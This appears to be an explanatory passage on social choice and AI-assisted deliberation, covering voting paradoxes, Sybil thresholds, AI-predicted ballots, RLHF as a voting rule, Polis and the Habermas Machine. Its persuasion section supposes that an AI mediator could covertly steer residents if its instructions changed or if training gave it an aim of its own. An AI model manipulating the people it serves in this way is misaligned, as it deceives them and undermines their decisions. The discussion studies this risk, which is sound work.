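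Under plurality, the wall is a necessary winner. But plurality gets this stability by ignoring second and third choices, and if everyone belongs, a majority of the panel ranks the wall last. So a system should not choose a rule just because membership disputes don't affect its result.

Each individually disputed member doubles the number of possible lists, so ten produce 1,024. The system can find a necessary winner without checking every list. For each rival, it admits only the disputed members whose ballots help that rival, and checks whether the leading option stays ahead. This works for plurality, the Borda count and pairwise majorities. Unknown preferences are harder to handle. *Determining Possible and Necessary Winners Given Partial Orders* (2014) proves that finding possible and necessary winners can be computationally hard even when each ballot leaves only a few comparisons open.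 The problem is tractable if the number of options is limited and all votes count equally, as when a street chooses between three designs.

A system can also estimate how likely each option is to win. *Possible Winners in Noisy Elections* (2014) considers elections where preferences are known but turnout is not. Its method calculates an option's chance of winning for each possible number of uncertain voters, drawn at random, and weights it by the probability that this many vote. For example, if all 40 owners and a random 25 of the 30 tenants vote, the barrier has about a 60 percent chance of winning. The estimate is useful when turnout is uncertain, but it would be misleading in a dispute about whether tenants have a right to vote, because that is not a matter of chance.

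### When voting makes the result worse

Under some rules, being admitted can leave a member worse off. Suppose the association first votes between the wall and the meadow, then between the winner and no barrier. Three members rank the wall first, no barrier second and the meadow last. Two rank no barrier first, the meadow second and the wall last. The wall wins both votes by three to two.

Now suppose that two downstream households join. They like the meadow best, then the wall, and no barrier least. With their votes, the meadow beats the wall by four to three, but then loses to no barrier by five to two. The newcomers get their last choice, though they would have got their second, the wall, if they had not joined.

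The *no-show paradox* occurs when a voter does better by staying away. A rule satisfies *participation* if this never happens. Plurality and the Borda count satisfy it if the group decides in advance how to break ties, because an extra ballot never gives a lower-ranked option more points than a higher-ranked one. Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that when there are four or more options, participation is violated by every rule that always picks a single winner and picks the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving* (2016) used software for solving logical puzzles to show that this conflict requires at least 12 voters.

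Moulin also found an exception for three options. The *maximin* rule picks the option whose worst result in a head-to-head vote is best. *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* (2024) sets out his result that maximin satisfies participation when there are three options and a fixed way of breaking ties. In the example above, after the newcomers join, the wall's worst result is three votes and each other option's is two, so the wall still wins and the newcomers lose nothing by voting.

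Moulin's theorem shows that the no-show paradox can happen, but not how often. A system that uses a Condorcet method with four or more options still can't guarantee that admitting people whose membership is disputed won't hurt them. It can check for this by counting the ballots with and without theirs. An opponent could do the same count and argue for admitting people whose votes would backfire.

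### Duplicated options

The list of options can also be wrong, because it can include essentially the same option twice. Suppose all 90 people vote, but a contractor offers two nearly identical designs for the barrier. If the 49 supporters split 25 to 24 between the designs, "no barrier" wins under plurality with 41 votes.

Duplicates can also help an option. If only owners and tenants vote, the option of no barrier beats the barrier by 36 votes to 34. Suppose the contractor then submits a second design that everyone considers slightly worse than the original. The supporters rank the original first, the copy second and no barrier third. The opponents rank no barrier first, the original second and the copy third. The Borda count gives the original 104 points and no barrier 72, so the original design now wins.

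Nicolaus Tideman addressed this problem in "Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules" (1987). Options are *clones* if no voter ranks any other option between them. A rule is independent of clones if adding or removing a clone never changes whether one of the clones wins or, if none does, which other option wins. Plurality and the Borda count fail this test. Tideman proposed *ranked pairs*, which accepts pairwise results from most to least decisive, skipping any that would create a cycle. Ranked pairs passes, apart from complications with ties. So does the Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts group statements, uses to rank its drafts. Independence of clones is more valuable now that an AI system can produce fifty versions of a proposal in a minute.

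None of these rules protects against duplicated voters. Two identical ballots might come from one person with two accounts or from two neighbours who agree. A rule that merged identical ballots would also take votes away from honest people who share an opinion.

### Duplicated voters

A *Sybil* is a false or duplicate identity that gives one person several votes. Suppose a share *s* of the ballots may be false, and the system can't tell which ones. In the worst case, all the false ballots support the proposal. The genuine ballots make up a share 1 − *s* of the total, and a majority of them is more than (1 − *s*)/2. To be sure of a genuine majority, the proposal therefore needs total support above

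*s* + (1 − *s*)/2 = (1 + *s*)/2.

If 10 percent of the ballots may be false, the threshold is 55 percent. On the street, nine of the 90 ballots could be false, so the barrier needs 50 votes, but it has 49. If all nine false ballots supported it, only 40 genuine voters did, while 41 opposed it.

Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon (2019), in *Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice*, reached the same threshold, which they describe as a simple majority plus half the share of Sybils. They wanted a rule with two properties. *Safety* means that Sybils cannot change the status quo against the will of the genuine voters. *Liveness* means that the genuine voters can change it even if all the Sybils oppose them. The threshold guarantees safety, but makes change harder:

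| Share of false ballots | Total support needed | Genuine support needed if every false ballot opposes the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | More than 50% | More than 50% |
| 10% | More than 55% | More than 61% |
| 20% | More than 60% | More than 75% |
| 30% | More than 65% | More than 93% |
| One third | More than 67% | Impossible |

Once Sybils cast a third of the ballots, they can block every proposal, even one that all the genuine voters support. Shahaf and his co-authors extended their approach to choosing among several competing proposals, where the same one-third limit applies. They also extended it to choosing a number, such as a tax rate, where their rule ignores enough of the most extreme votes to limit the Sybils' influence.

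The rule favours the status quo, so it violates May's condition that both options get equal treatment. Shahaf and his co-authors accepted this because earlier work by Vincent Conitzer and colleagues had shown that, without a default option, a rule can remove the incentive to create false identities only by picking a winner at random whenever voters are not unanimous. But keeping the status quo is not always safe. In a flood, the street is in more danger without the barrier, and someone who wants to block the barrier needs fewer false ballots than someone who wants to get it approved.

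The threshold also depends on an estimate of *s*. Shahaf and his co-authors suggest investigating a random sample of voters and adding a margin for error, which can be large. If five of 50 sampled voters in a big online community are fake, the true share could plausibly be close to 20 percent, which would raise the threshold from 55 to 60 percent. When the system knows which ballots are in doubt, it should look for a necessary winner instead. For example, if all nine doubtful ballots on the street opposed the barrier, the barrier would win whether or not they counted.

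Absent members make the problem worse, because they might oppose the proposal. Meir, Shapiro and colleagues (2020), in *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation*, studied a rule that adds fictitious votes for the status quo. Suppose a register of 100 names includes ten Sybils and 20 genuine members who don't vote. The rule adds 30 votes for the status quo to the 80 ballots cast, so a proposal needs at least 56 of the 80 to pass. Even if all ten Sybils support it, so do at least 46 of the 90 genuine members, which is a majority even if every absent member opposes it.

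Meir and colleagues proved that a rule can guarantee both safety and liveness only if three times the share of Sybils plus twice the share of absent members is less than one. With 10 percent Sybils, for example, fewer than 35 percent of the people on the register can be absent. Beyond this limit, the same ballots could come from genuine supporters opposed by Sybils or from Sybils posing as supporters. Real votes often fall far outside the limit. Meir and colleagues cite a participatory budgeting programme in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in which only 7.5 percent of about 64,000 eligible voters took part. If those who vote are a random sample of the genuine members, the condition weakens to three times the share of Sybils plus the share of absent members being less than one. Even then, with turnout like Cambridge's, Sybils would have to make up less than 2.5 percent of the register.

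### Votes cast or predicted by AI

One response to low turnout is to let someone else vote for absent members. Meir and colleagues consider a version in which each absent member delegates to the active voter with the closest views. They find that this works well even when few people vote, if the active voters are a random sample. Carla could instead tell an AI agent what she cares about and let it vote on routine matters, while keeping the right to check and overrule it. A system could also predict the ballot of a member who has given no instructions, but this raises a harder question of consent, since that member may have stayed away on purpose.

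In "Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making" (2025), Daniel Jarrett and colleagues proposed judging an AI representative by whether the group reaches the same decision it would have reached if the person had taken part. They trained language models to stand in for participants in a consensus-finding exercise and concluded that the approach was feasible. Their standard is easier to meet when the vote isn't close. If all 90 people on the street vote through agents, the barrier still wins when three of its supporters' agents wrongly vote against it, but a fourth such error produces a tie.

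Predicting individuals is harder than predicting groups. For "Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People" (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. The model predicted people's answers to a standard social survey 85 percent as accurately as those people repeated their own answers two weeks later. In a larger test in 2025, Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues compared people with AI "digital twins", built from extensive data about each person, across 19 studies and 164 outcomes. The correlation between a twin's answers and the real person's averaged only about 0.2, where 1 would be perfect. The twins' answers also varied less than people's did, and they were more accurate for participants who were educated, well paid and politically moderate. Newer models may do better, but a system that uses such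 predictions could represent some members much worse than others.

Errors in predicted ballots don't necessarily cancel out. Suppose only the owners vote, and a model predicts the ballots of the 30 tenants, eight of whom support the barrier. If each prediction has a 70 percent chance of being right, the model will count about 12 tenants as supporters. The barrier then wins by roughly 38 to 32, although it would have lost by 34 to 36 if the tenants had voted themselves. The model isn't biased towards the barrier, but it makes more mistakes in total about the larger camp, which pulls the tenants' predicted vote towards an even split. A model that treated all tenants as typical tenants would err in the other direction and count all 30 as opponents.

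A wrong prediction also distorts the result more than a Sybil, because it moves a vote from one side to the other. If a share *e* of all ballots may be wrongly predicted, a proposal needs support above 1/2 + *e* to guarantee a real majority. For a share of 10 percent, the threshold is 60 percent, compared with 55 percent for the same share of Sybils.

A safer use of predictions is to decide whom to contact. The system can treat absent members' ballots as unknown, check whether they could change the result, and, if they could, ask those members directly. Agents that vote on instructions avoid some of the problems with prediction, but if one company runs the agents for half the street, a fault or a takeover could change many votes at once, even though every agent belongs to a real person.

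### The voting rule inside AI training

Developers already combine many people's preferences when they train language models on human feedback. Typically, annotators compare two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. A reward model learns to predict these choices, and the developer then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. If annotators disagree because they want different things, this process works as a voting rule, even if nobody intended it to.

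*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on what that rule is. Given unlimited data and a reward model that can score each response freely, the standard method ranks responses by their Borda scores, which here means the probability that a random annotator prefers the response to a random alternative. This is because, at the best fit, each response's predicted average win rate equals its actual one, so responses that win more often get higher scores. The method therefore tends to favour responses that many people find acceptable over ones that people either love or hate. Some developers first take a majority vote on each pair of responses, which changes the rule to *Copeland's*. That rule ranks responses by how many pairwise contests they win. In the panel example where the Borda count chose the meadow although five of nine people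 preferred the wall, Copeland's rule would choose the wall.

Like the Borda count, the method is also vulnerable to clones, because adding near-copies of a response can change the scores of other responses. Language models often produce such near-copies by phrasing the same answer in many ways. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses in crowded regions, but someone must first define when two responses are similar. Practical reward models can also violate the weak Pareto principle. They score every response with the same limited set of parameters, so the best overall fit can rank one response above another that every annotator prefers.

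Another training method uses *maximal lotteries*, which choose a random mixture of responses that no other mixture beats on average. In Ada, Ben and Carla's cycle, each option would get a one-third chance. That seems reasonable for a chatbot answering thousands of people, but less so for residents who can build only one barrier on their street.

The annotators are the voters, whatever rule training uses. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* points out that annotators are usually not the people with a stake in the system. The Stanford chapter adds that the result depends on which annotators judge which pairs. An annotator who labels twice as many comparisons as another can have about twice the influence.

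## AI systems that draft and test group statements

A voting rule can only choose between the options on the ballot. The panel of nine voted on three options that someone had listed: a high wall, a lower wall with a meadow, and no barrier. If most residents would have preferred a wall that landlords pay for, no method of counting those ballots could have revealed it. Language models can read what members write in their own words and draft options that nobody has proposed.

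Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, give the example of the 2016 Brexit referendum, in which voters could choose the status quo or a clean break with the European Union but nothing in between, even if an intermediate arrangement would have had much more support. Nobody has voted on a newly drafted option, so a system that drafts options must also test them, either by asking group members or by predicting their answers from what they have written.

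### Polis

Polis is an online consultation platform that predates modern language models. Participants write the options themselves, and software looks for the ones with broad support:

1. An organiser asks a question, and participants submit short statements in response.
2. Participants vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's statements, but cannot reply to them.
3. The software places people who vote alike close together on a map and divides them into clusters.
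4. A report lists the statements that set each cluster apart and those that have support across clusters.

Christopher Small and colleagues explained the method in "Polis: Scaling Deliberation by Mapping High Dimensional Opinion Spaces" (2021). To score a statement's support across clusters, they take the share of each cluster that agrees with it and multiply these shares, with a small correction for statements that have few votes. Suppose the 90 residents fall into clusters of 60 and 30 (leaving out the correction):

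| Statement | Agree in cluster of 60 | Agree in cluster of 30 | Agree overall | Product of shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flooding is the street's most urgent problem | 57 (95%) | 3 (10%) | 60 | 0.095 |
| Households on the bend should get compensation | 36 (60%) | 18 (60%) | 54 | 0.36 |

The statement about urgency ranks higher by a simple count, but the one about compensation ranks higher by the product across clusters. Multiplying makes it hard for a statement to rank highly if a small cluster rejects it, even when a large cluster supports it.

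According to *Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), Taiwan and Australia have used Polis for national policymaking. The United Nations has used a similar platform, Remesh, in peacebuilding. But Polis can only select statements that participants have written. If one resident proposes compensation and another proposes a lower wall, the software can't combine the two ideas. A statement can also score well because it settles very little. The compensation proposal, for example, leaves open whether to build a wall at all.

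### The Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine, a system from Google DeepMind, writes the compromise itself. Its name refers to the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it mostly on groups of about five British adults. Each question took about 15 minutes:

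1. Each member privately writes an opinion of up to 200 words.
2. A language model drafts many candidate statements from these opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the candidates, based on what that member wrote.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings, using a voting rule that near-duplicates cannot distort, to choose which drafts to show the group.
5. Members rank these drafts themselves, and the same voting rule picks a winner.
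6. Each member privately writes a critique of the winner, and the system drafts revised statements that take the critiques into account.
7. Members rank the revised statements, then choose between the best of them and the earlier winner.

Mediators call this *caucus mediation*, because they meet each party separately and the parties never talk to one another. In the street example, the machine might first draft a statement that supports the barrier and includes a line about keeping costs low. Carla could object that even a low levy would raise her rent, and the next draft might ask landlords to absorb the cost.

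The experiments are a few years old, and the system ran on Chinchilla, a 2022 language model. In the main comparison, 439 people took part in 75 groups. One randomly chosen person in each group acted as mediator, received some training, and was promised a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Members preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56 percent of the time. The odds of a stronger endorsement were 1.36 times as high for the machine's statements. This is a modest advantage over amateurs, and the experiment doesn't show how the machine would compare with professionals. A separate panel of 155 raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at including the minority's view.

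Critiques improved the statements. In three further sets of groups, with 1,692 people in total, members preferred the revised statement to the first one 64 to 68 percent of the time. People might like a text more just because they worked on it, so Tessler and colleagues ran another experiment in which everyone wrote critiques but the machine used them for only some of the drafts. Members still ranked those drafts higher.

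The process also brought members' positions closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the difference between the percentages of a group on each side of an issue, so a three-to-two split scores 20 and a four-to-one split scores 60. Scores rose by about eight points on average, equivalent to one person joining the majority in every fifth group that had split three to two. Agreement did not change among another 372 people who only read and rated one another's opinions. But an exploratory analysis found similar convergence in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, so the convergence may come from private mediation, whether by a person or an AI.

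Minorities made up 29 percent of a divided group on average, and an analysis of the texts found that the machine's first statements gave their opinions the same weight. After the critiques, the weight rose to 36 percent. Members' own positions still moved towards the majority more often than away from it. The majority grew in 29 to 32 percent of divided rounds, and the minority grew in 20 to 26 percent.

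Tessler and colleagues replicated the main results in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, whom the Sortition Foundation selected to represent the British population. Independent replications seem to be lacking, and later work has mostly changed the design instead. *Habermolt* (2026) argues that the machine saves the mediator's time but not that of the members, who still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, so it delegates the deliberation to AI representatives. That would help a tenant who works nights, but it carries the same risk of error as predicted ballots.

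### Several statements instead of one

A single statement may describe a divided group badly. Fish and colleagues designed a system that produces a *slate* of several statements, which may contradict one another. It relies on two kinds of request to a language model:

- The *discriminative query* takes a member and a statement, and predicts how highly the member would rate that statement as a summary of their own view.
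- The *generative query* takes a set of members and a number *r*, and drafts the statement whose *r*-th highest rating among them is as high as possible. With *r* = 3, it looks for a statement that some three members would all rate highly.

Fish and colleagues wanted to guarantee that every large enough group with similar views is represented. They call their condition *balanced justified representation*. Suppose *n* members need a slate of *k* statements. A slate meets the condition if it is possible to match each member to one statement on it so that:

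- each statement has *n*/*k* members, rounded up or down, and
- there is no group of at least *n*/*k* members who would all give some possible statement a rating of at least *θ*, for some number *θ*, while all of them rate their own matched statements below *θ*.

The possible statements include ones that nobody has written yet. Suppose the panel of nine wants a slate of three, so any three members with similar views are a large enough group. To keep the example small, we assume the model can write only four statements, which members rate from 0 to 6.

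| Possible statement | Three owners | Fourth owner | Three tenants | Two downstream households |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build the high wall this year | 6 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Build only if landlords bear the cost | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Build the lower wall with a meadow | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Protect the street in a way that is fair to all | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The procedure adds one statement at a time:

1. The third-highest ratings are 6 for the high wall, 5 for the landlords' statement, 4 for the meadow and 3 for fairness. The high wall joins the slate, and the system matches it to the three owners who gave it a 6.
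2. Among the other six members, the third-highest ratings are 1, 5, 4 and 3. The landlords' statement joins the slate, matched to the three tenants.
3. The fourth owner and the two downstream households remain. Their third-highest ratings are 1, 1, 4 and 3, so they get the meadow.

Replacing the statement about landlords with the one about fairness would make the slate fail the condition, because the three tenants would all give the statement about landlords a 5 but would give nothing on the new slate more than a 3. The fourth owner prefers the high wall to the meadow, but he has no such complaint about the slate the procedure chose. Only the four owners rate the high wall at 5 or more, and any three of them include someone who already has the high wall.

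A system that had to write a single statement and maximized the lowest rating would choose the one about fairness, because nobody rates it below 3. The slate avoids such bland wording, but its guarantee does not protect minorities smaller than *n*/*k*. The two downstream households got a statement they like only because the fourth owner could accept it too. With a slate of five, *n*/*k* falls to 1.8, so two people are enough. Whoever sets the length of the slate therefore also decides how small a group the guarantee can cover.

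Fish and colleagues proved that the procedure always meets the condition if the model answers both kinds of query perfectly. But the generative query has to take in the views of every remaining member, which is impractical for a large group. They also showed that if each generative query covers at most an eighth of the members, the number of queries needed can grow exponentially with the group's size. This worst case requires very unusual preferences. If people's views have some structure, such as a few underlying dimensions, random samples of members are enough to meet the condition with high probability, and the samples need not grow with the group.

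Fish and colleagues tested how well GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, could predict people's ratings of statements. They asked 100 US residents for their views on abortion policy and had each rate five statements. GPT-4o then predicted each rating from the person's other answers. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on a scale from 0 to 6. When two real ratings differed, the model ordered them correctly 87 percent of the time. Drafting was harder because, although the model wrote good statements for a given set of people, it struggled to work out which people could agree. Fish and colleagues used a clustering method for that step.

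They then produced a slate of five statements from the participants' views and showed it to a new sample of 100 US residents, matching 20 people to each statement. Eighty-four of the 100 said that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one rated it below "well". This suggests that the slate represented the wider public and not just the original participants, but it doesn't show that the slate would help people with opposing views reach a decision.

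Boehmer and colleagues adapted the guarantee to errors in the model's answers and to a limit on the slate's total length. The larger the errors, the larger a group must be, and the worse its members' current statements must be, before the guarantee protects them. The length limit lets small groups claim short statements. If nine people share a slate of 100 words, two of them are entitled to a statement of up to 22 words. Statement length also matters for the balance requirement. If nine people hold one opinion and a tenth holds the opposite, two statements of equal length would suggest an even split. Under Boehmer and colleagues' rule, the majority's opinion takes up nine tenths of the space.

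Boehmer and colleagues tested their system, PROSE, on drug reviews and on Polis comments about city improvements. It did better than four simpler methods on satisfaction and proportionality. Since the comments already existed, a language model had to estimate how satisfied their writers would be, so the results depend on the accuracy of those estimates.

### Helping members think before they talk

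An AI system can also help before anyone drafts anything. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, published a randomised trial in October 2026 with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Each group discussed one of three policies: work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), an end to federal funding for public broadcasting, or live facial recognition by police. Before the discussion, participants spent seven minutes in one of three ways:

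- In 128 groups, they talked with a chatbot that asked about their views, what they knew and what they only assumed, and how an opponent might reason. It had instructions to stay neutral and not to press anyone to change their mind.
- In 132 groups, they answered similar questions in writing, without AI.
- In 131 groups, they watched an unrelated video.

Li and colleagues scored the discussions on a standard index, which gives higher scores when people give reasons, respect counterarguments and look for agreement. The chatbot groups scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the video groups and 0.27 higher than the writing groups, so about 62 percent of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group. Writing alone brought no detectable improvement over video. The benefit was concentrated in the 303 groups whose members disagreed at the start, where the chatbot groups scored 0.38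 standard deviations higher than the video groups.

Before the discussion, people who had used the chatbot also reported slightly more empathy with their opponents and a slightly better understanding of their opponents' reasons than those who had only written. Those who had only written took more extreme positions than those who had watched the video. Most of these differences had faded after the discussion.

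One weakness is that the same language model guided the reflection and scored the discussions, so it might have favoured arguments in its own style. Li and colleagues checked its scores against a second model and against human ratings of 108 messages, and found good agreement. The trial did not measure decisions, so it is also unclear how much they improve when discussions are better. For the street, though, seven minutes per person is a short time to spend finding out whether Ben knows where his figure of 10 percent comes from.

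### Reporting that a group has not agreed

Most of these tools look for agreement, but *KITA AI* (Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues, September 2026) presents a system that treats a failure to converge as a result in its own right. KITA first builds a list of people with a stake in a policy, each with a demographic profile and an ethical outlook. Language models then play these people in a structured debate. Every objection must quote the argument it attacks, and an unanswered objection counts as conceded. The program turns the debate into a map of arguments to check whether any proposal survives. Finally, KITA assesses each proposal by several standards, such as the UN Sustainable Development Goals.

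For the flood barrier, a KITA report might show that the owners' and tenants' proposals both survive the debate but conflict over who pays. This would be more useful to the association than a polished paragraph that avoids the conflict. But the debaters are invented, and Mayoral-Macau and colleagues warn that the debaters' arguments carry the biases of the underlying models and are no substitute for consulting the population. They describe how users can test KITA on past policy debates, but report no measurements of how well it performs. They also note that the system cannot recover a missing viewpoint later in the process. For example, if the list of characters leaves out the households on the bend, the debate will not reveal that the barrier could flood them.

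### What agreement on a text shows

Suppose a system drafts this statement: "The association should protect the street from flooding at a cost that residents can afford." Ada, Ben and Carla could all endorse it. Ada takes it as approval for the barrier. Ben thinks sandbags are enough protection against a flood he does not expect. Carla thinks it rules out anything that raises her rent. When the association asks for the levy, the dispute will start again, and each of them will be able to quote the statement in support. (Members can also agree on a precise option for opposite reasons, which is a separate problem.)

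Optimising a system for endorsement favours vague statements, because every specific commitment gives someone a reason to object. Tessler and colleagues' experiments with the Habermas Machine offer some reassurance, since outside raters found its statements more informative than human-written ones. But the groups were small, and members of the same team have since warned that the method could produce short, bland statements if it tried to satisfy thousands of people. The experiments also measured how strongly participants endorsed a statement, not whether they would all act on it in the same way.

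A system could test this after the vote by asking each member what the statement implies about whether the association will build this year, who will pay, and what happens to the households on the bend. If Ada and Carla answer differently, the group has agreed on the wording but not on a decision, and the next draft should address those differences. The questions would take a few minutes and would be worth asking before anyone signs a contract.

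Builders of these tools don't claim that endorsement means full agreement. A later essay on the Habermas Machine, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026, attributed to Tessler and co-authors in *Habermolt*), defines common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, without necessarily believing it. On this view, a good statement can also set out where members differ, so that a later vote or negotiation can focus on those points. Some members may endorse a statement simply because they think the process was fair.

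Some critics reject consensus as a goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's 2025 argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with Habermas's own theory, which treats consensus as a precondition for the right kind of discussion, not its target. This objection is weaker when a group uses the system's statement to start a discussion rather than end it.

### How the drafter influences the group

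Whoever writes the proposals has power, even if everyone else votes. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal analysed this in "Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo" (1978). Suppose the seven members, who favour walls of 0, 0, 1, 1.5, 2, 2 and 3 metres, each prefer whichever option is closer to their ideal. In an open contest, the median of 1.5 metres wins. But if a drafter offers only a wall of 2.9 metres or no wall, the wall wins four votes to three. The member who wants 1.5 metres votes for it because 2.9 is slightly closer to 1.5 than zero is.

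The drafter loses this power if members can add proposals of their own. If 1.5 metres were also on the ballot, it would beat 2.9 metres by six votes to one. The Habermas Machine gives members some of this protection, because they rank several drafts and can ask for changes. They still depend on the machine to put their critiques into the next draft.

Tessler and colleagues tested whether bias in the machine had shifted people's opinions. In the virtual assembly, opinions shifted in the same direction on five of nine questions. For instance, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 percent. If the machine had caused such shifts, groups whose statements leaned further to one side than their members' opinions should have moved further toward that side. Tessler and colleagues found no significant relationship between the two. This is evidence against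 a large effect, but the test could have missed a small one. It also measured only whether a statement leaned for or against a proposal, not which arguments the statement left out.

A drafter may also consistently favour some groups of people. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, had language models rank the stakeholders in business decisions and turned the rankings into weights. For Meta's Llama, Park compared versions from before and after *alignment training*, in which a developer trains a model towards values such as safety and honesty. The training shifted the weights in particular directions rather than making them more neutral, and could reverse the original order of priority. An association that chooses a commercial model for its neutrality may therefore adopt the vendor's priorities without knowing it.

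Park also studied whether users can change a model's recommendations by describing the situation differently. He treated training as a limit on how far a model's answers can move from their usual pattern. If a model normally recommends an option with probability *p*, the smallest shift that brings it to an even chance is −½ ln(4*p*(1 − *p*)). This is 0.51 for a probability of 90 percent and 1.61 for 99 percent, so the more consistently a model recommends an option, the harder it is to change that recommendation. In his experiments, alignment training made Llama much less able to change its recommendation, even when the circumstances justified a change. Commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic were at least comparably rigid, although Park could not compare them with their versions before alignment training. An instruction to "give tenants equal weight" may therefore have less effect than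 the association expects. The association could check this by giving the same opinions to models from different vendors and comparing whose concerns each draft puts first.

Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg responded to the Habermas Machine in a letter to *Science* in May 2025. According to a summary in MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)*, they suggested that participants may trust the system because they think it is objective and misunderstand its design choices, such as how it ranks statements. If so, people might endorse a machine's statement that they would question if a neighbour had written it.

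The risk is greater when a system talks to members one at a time. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, AI changed opinions on British policies by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters, although the debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win £1,000. Coaching the debaters against the AI did not close the gap. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity.

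Unlike a mediator, which is instructed to be neutral, these systems were instructed to persuade, but the results show what a drafter could do if someone changed its instructions or if its training gave it an aim of its own. A private chat about the barrier would look much the same to Ben whether the system was helping him think or working for the contractor.

Hackenburg and colleagues also found that much of the AI's advantage came from writing longer replies faster. Its replies averaged 294 words and came almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the AI had to keep to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Short replies therefore reduce a system's influence, but a mediator as persuasive as a champion debater could still sway the residents of a street.

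People who build mediation tools take the danger seriously. Christopher Summerfield worked on both the Habermas Machine and the persuasion experiments. Researchers on the Habermas Machine have warned that one-to-one coaching, which builds rapport, carries an added risk of manipulation and needs careful monitoring. Others have tried to remove the risk through design. The chatbot in the trial by Li and colleagues asks questions instead of supplying arguments, and is instructed to write only two or three sentences at a time.

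Li and colleagues also checked whether their chatbot had steered people. Before the discussion, 30 percent of participants who used it had already shifted their position, compared with 17 percent of those who watched the video. But over the whole study, opinions moved by about the same amount (0.73 to 0.79 points on a seven-point scale) and in the same direction in all three conditions. This is good evidence that the chatbot, which had neutral instructions, did not push people towards a particular view. An association that uses such a tool could ask to see its instructions and let members read one another's transcripts if they agree to share them.

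## Disagreement about facts: exchanging evidence and pooling probabilities

Ada puts the chance of a serious flood within ten years at 30 percent, and Ben puts it at 10 percent. A well-drafted statement won't change either estimate, but an AI system can help them exchange evidence, which may bring the estimates closer together. If the estimates still differ when the group has to decide, the system can pool them into one probability.

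### Aumann's theorem

A *prior* is a person's probability for an event before seeing some evidence, and a *posterior* is their probability afterwards. A fact is *common knowledge* between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal, even if the two people have quite different evidence.

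Aumann's example is a coin of unknown bias. Two people consider every bias equally likely, and each tosses the coin once in private. One sees heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other sees tails and puts it at 1/3. Once they exchange these figures, each can work out what the other saw, and both settle on 1/2.

It is not enough for each person to know the other's figure. Suppose the river is in one of four equally likely situations, and Ada and Ben have different partial information about which one it is. (The structure comes from another of Aumann's examples.)

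| Situation | Flood? | What Ada would know | What Ben would know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | It is 1 or 2 | It is 1, 2 or 3 |
| 2 | No | It is 1 or 2 | It is 1, 2 or 3 |
| 3 | No | It is 3 or 4 | It is 1, 2 or 3 |
| 4 | Yes | It is 3 or 4 | It is 4 |

The real situation is 1, so Ada puts the chance of a flood at 1/2 and Ben puts it at 1/3. Each can work out the other's figure. But Ben can't rule out situation 3, in which Ada would not know whether his figure was 1/3 or 1. The figures are therefore not common knowledge, and the disagreement can persist. If they talk, they reach agreement. Ben announces 1/3, which rules out situation 4. Ada then repeats her 1/2. In situation 3 she would now have said 0, so Ben rules out situation 3 and moves to 1/2.

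The proof starts with all the possibilities consistent with Ada and Ben's common knowledge. These divide into groups according to the information Ada might have. Her posterior is common knowledge, so it must be the same in every group, and it therefore equals the probability of the event given their common knowledge. The same is true of Ben's posterior. Because they share a prior, that probability is the same for both, so their posteriors are equal.

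Residents may not meet the theorem's conditions, which require them to update correctly, report honestly and trust each other to do both. The most disputed condition is the shared prior. The economist John Harsanyi argued that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann thought his theorem might count against this view, since people who respect each other's opinions often disagree, though this may be because they suspect each other of systematic errors. He also pointed out that reconciling probabilities makes sense if people are implicitly exchanging information, but not if their priors differ innately.

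### How much talking it takes

Aumann's theorem doesn't tell us how long the conversation will last. Aaronson (2005), in *The Complexity of Agreement*, studied two people with a shared prior who take turns announcing their current estimates. He asked when those estimates would be within *ε* of each other with probability at least 1 − *δ*, and proved that this takes at most

1/(*δε*²)

messages. To get within 25 percentage points with 75 percent probability, they need at most 64 messages. To get within 10 points with 90 percent probability, they need at most 1,000. The bound doesn't depend on how much either person knows, so it is the same for two hydrologists with decades of observations as for Ada and Ben.

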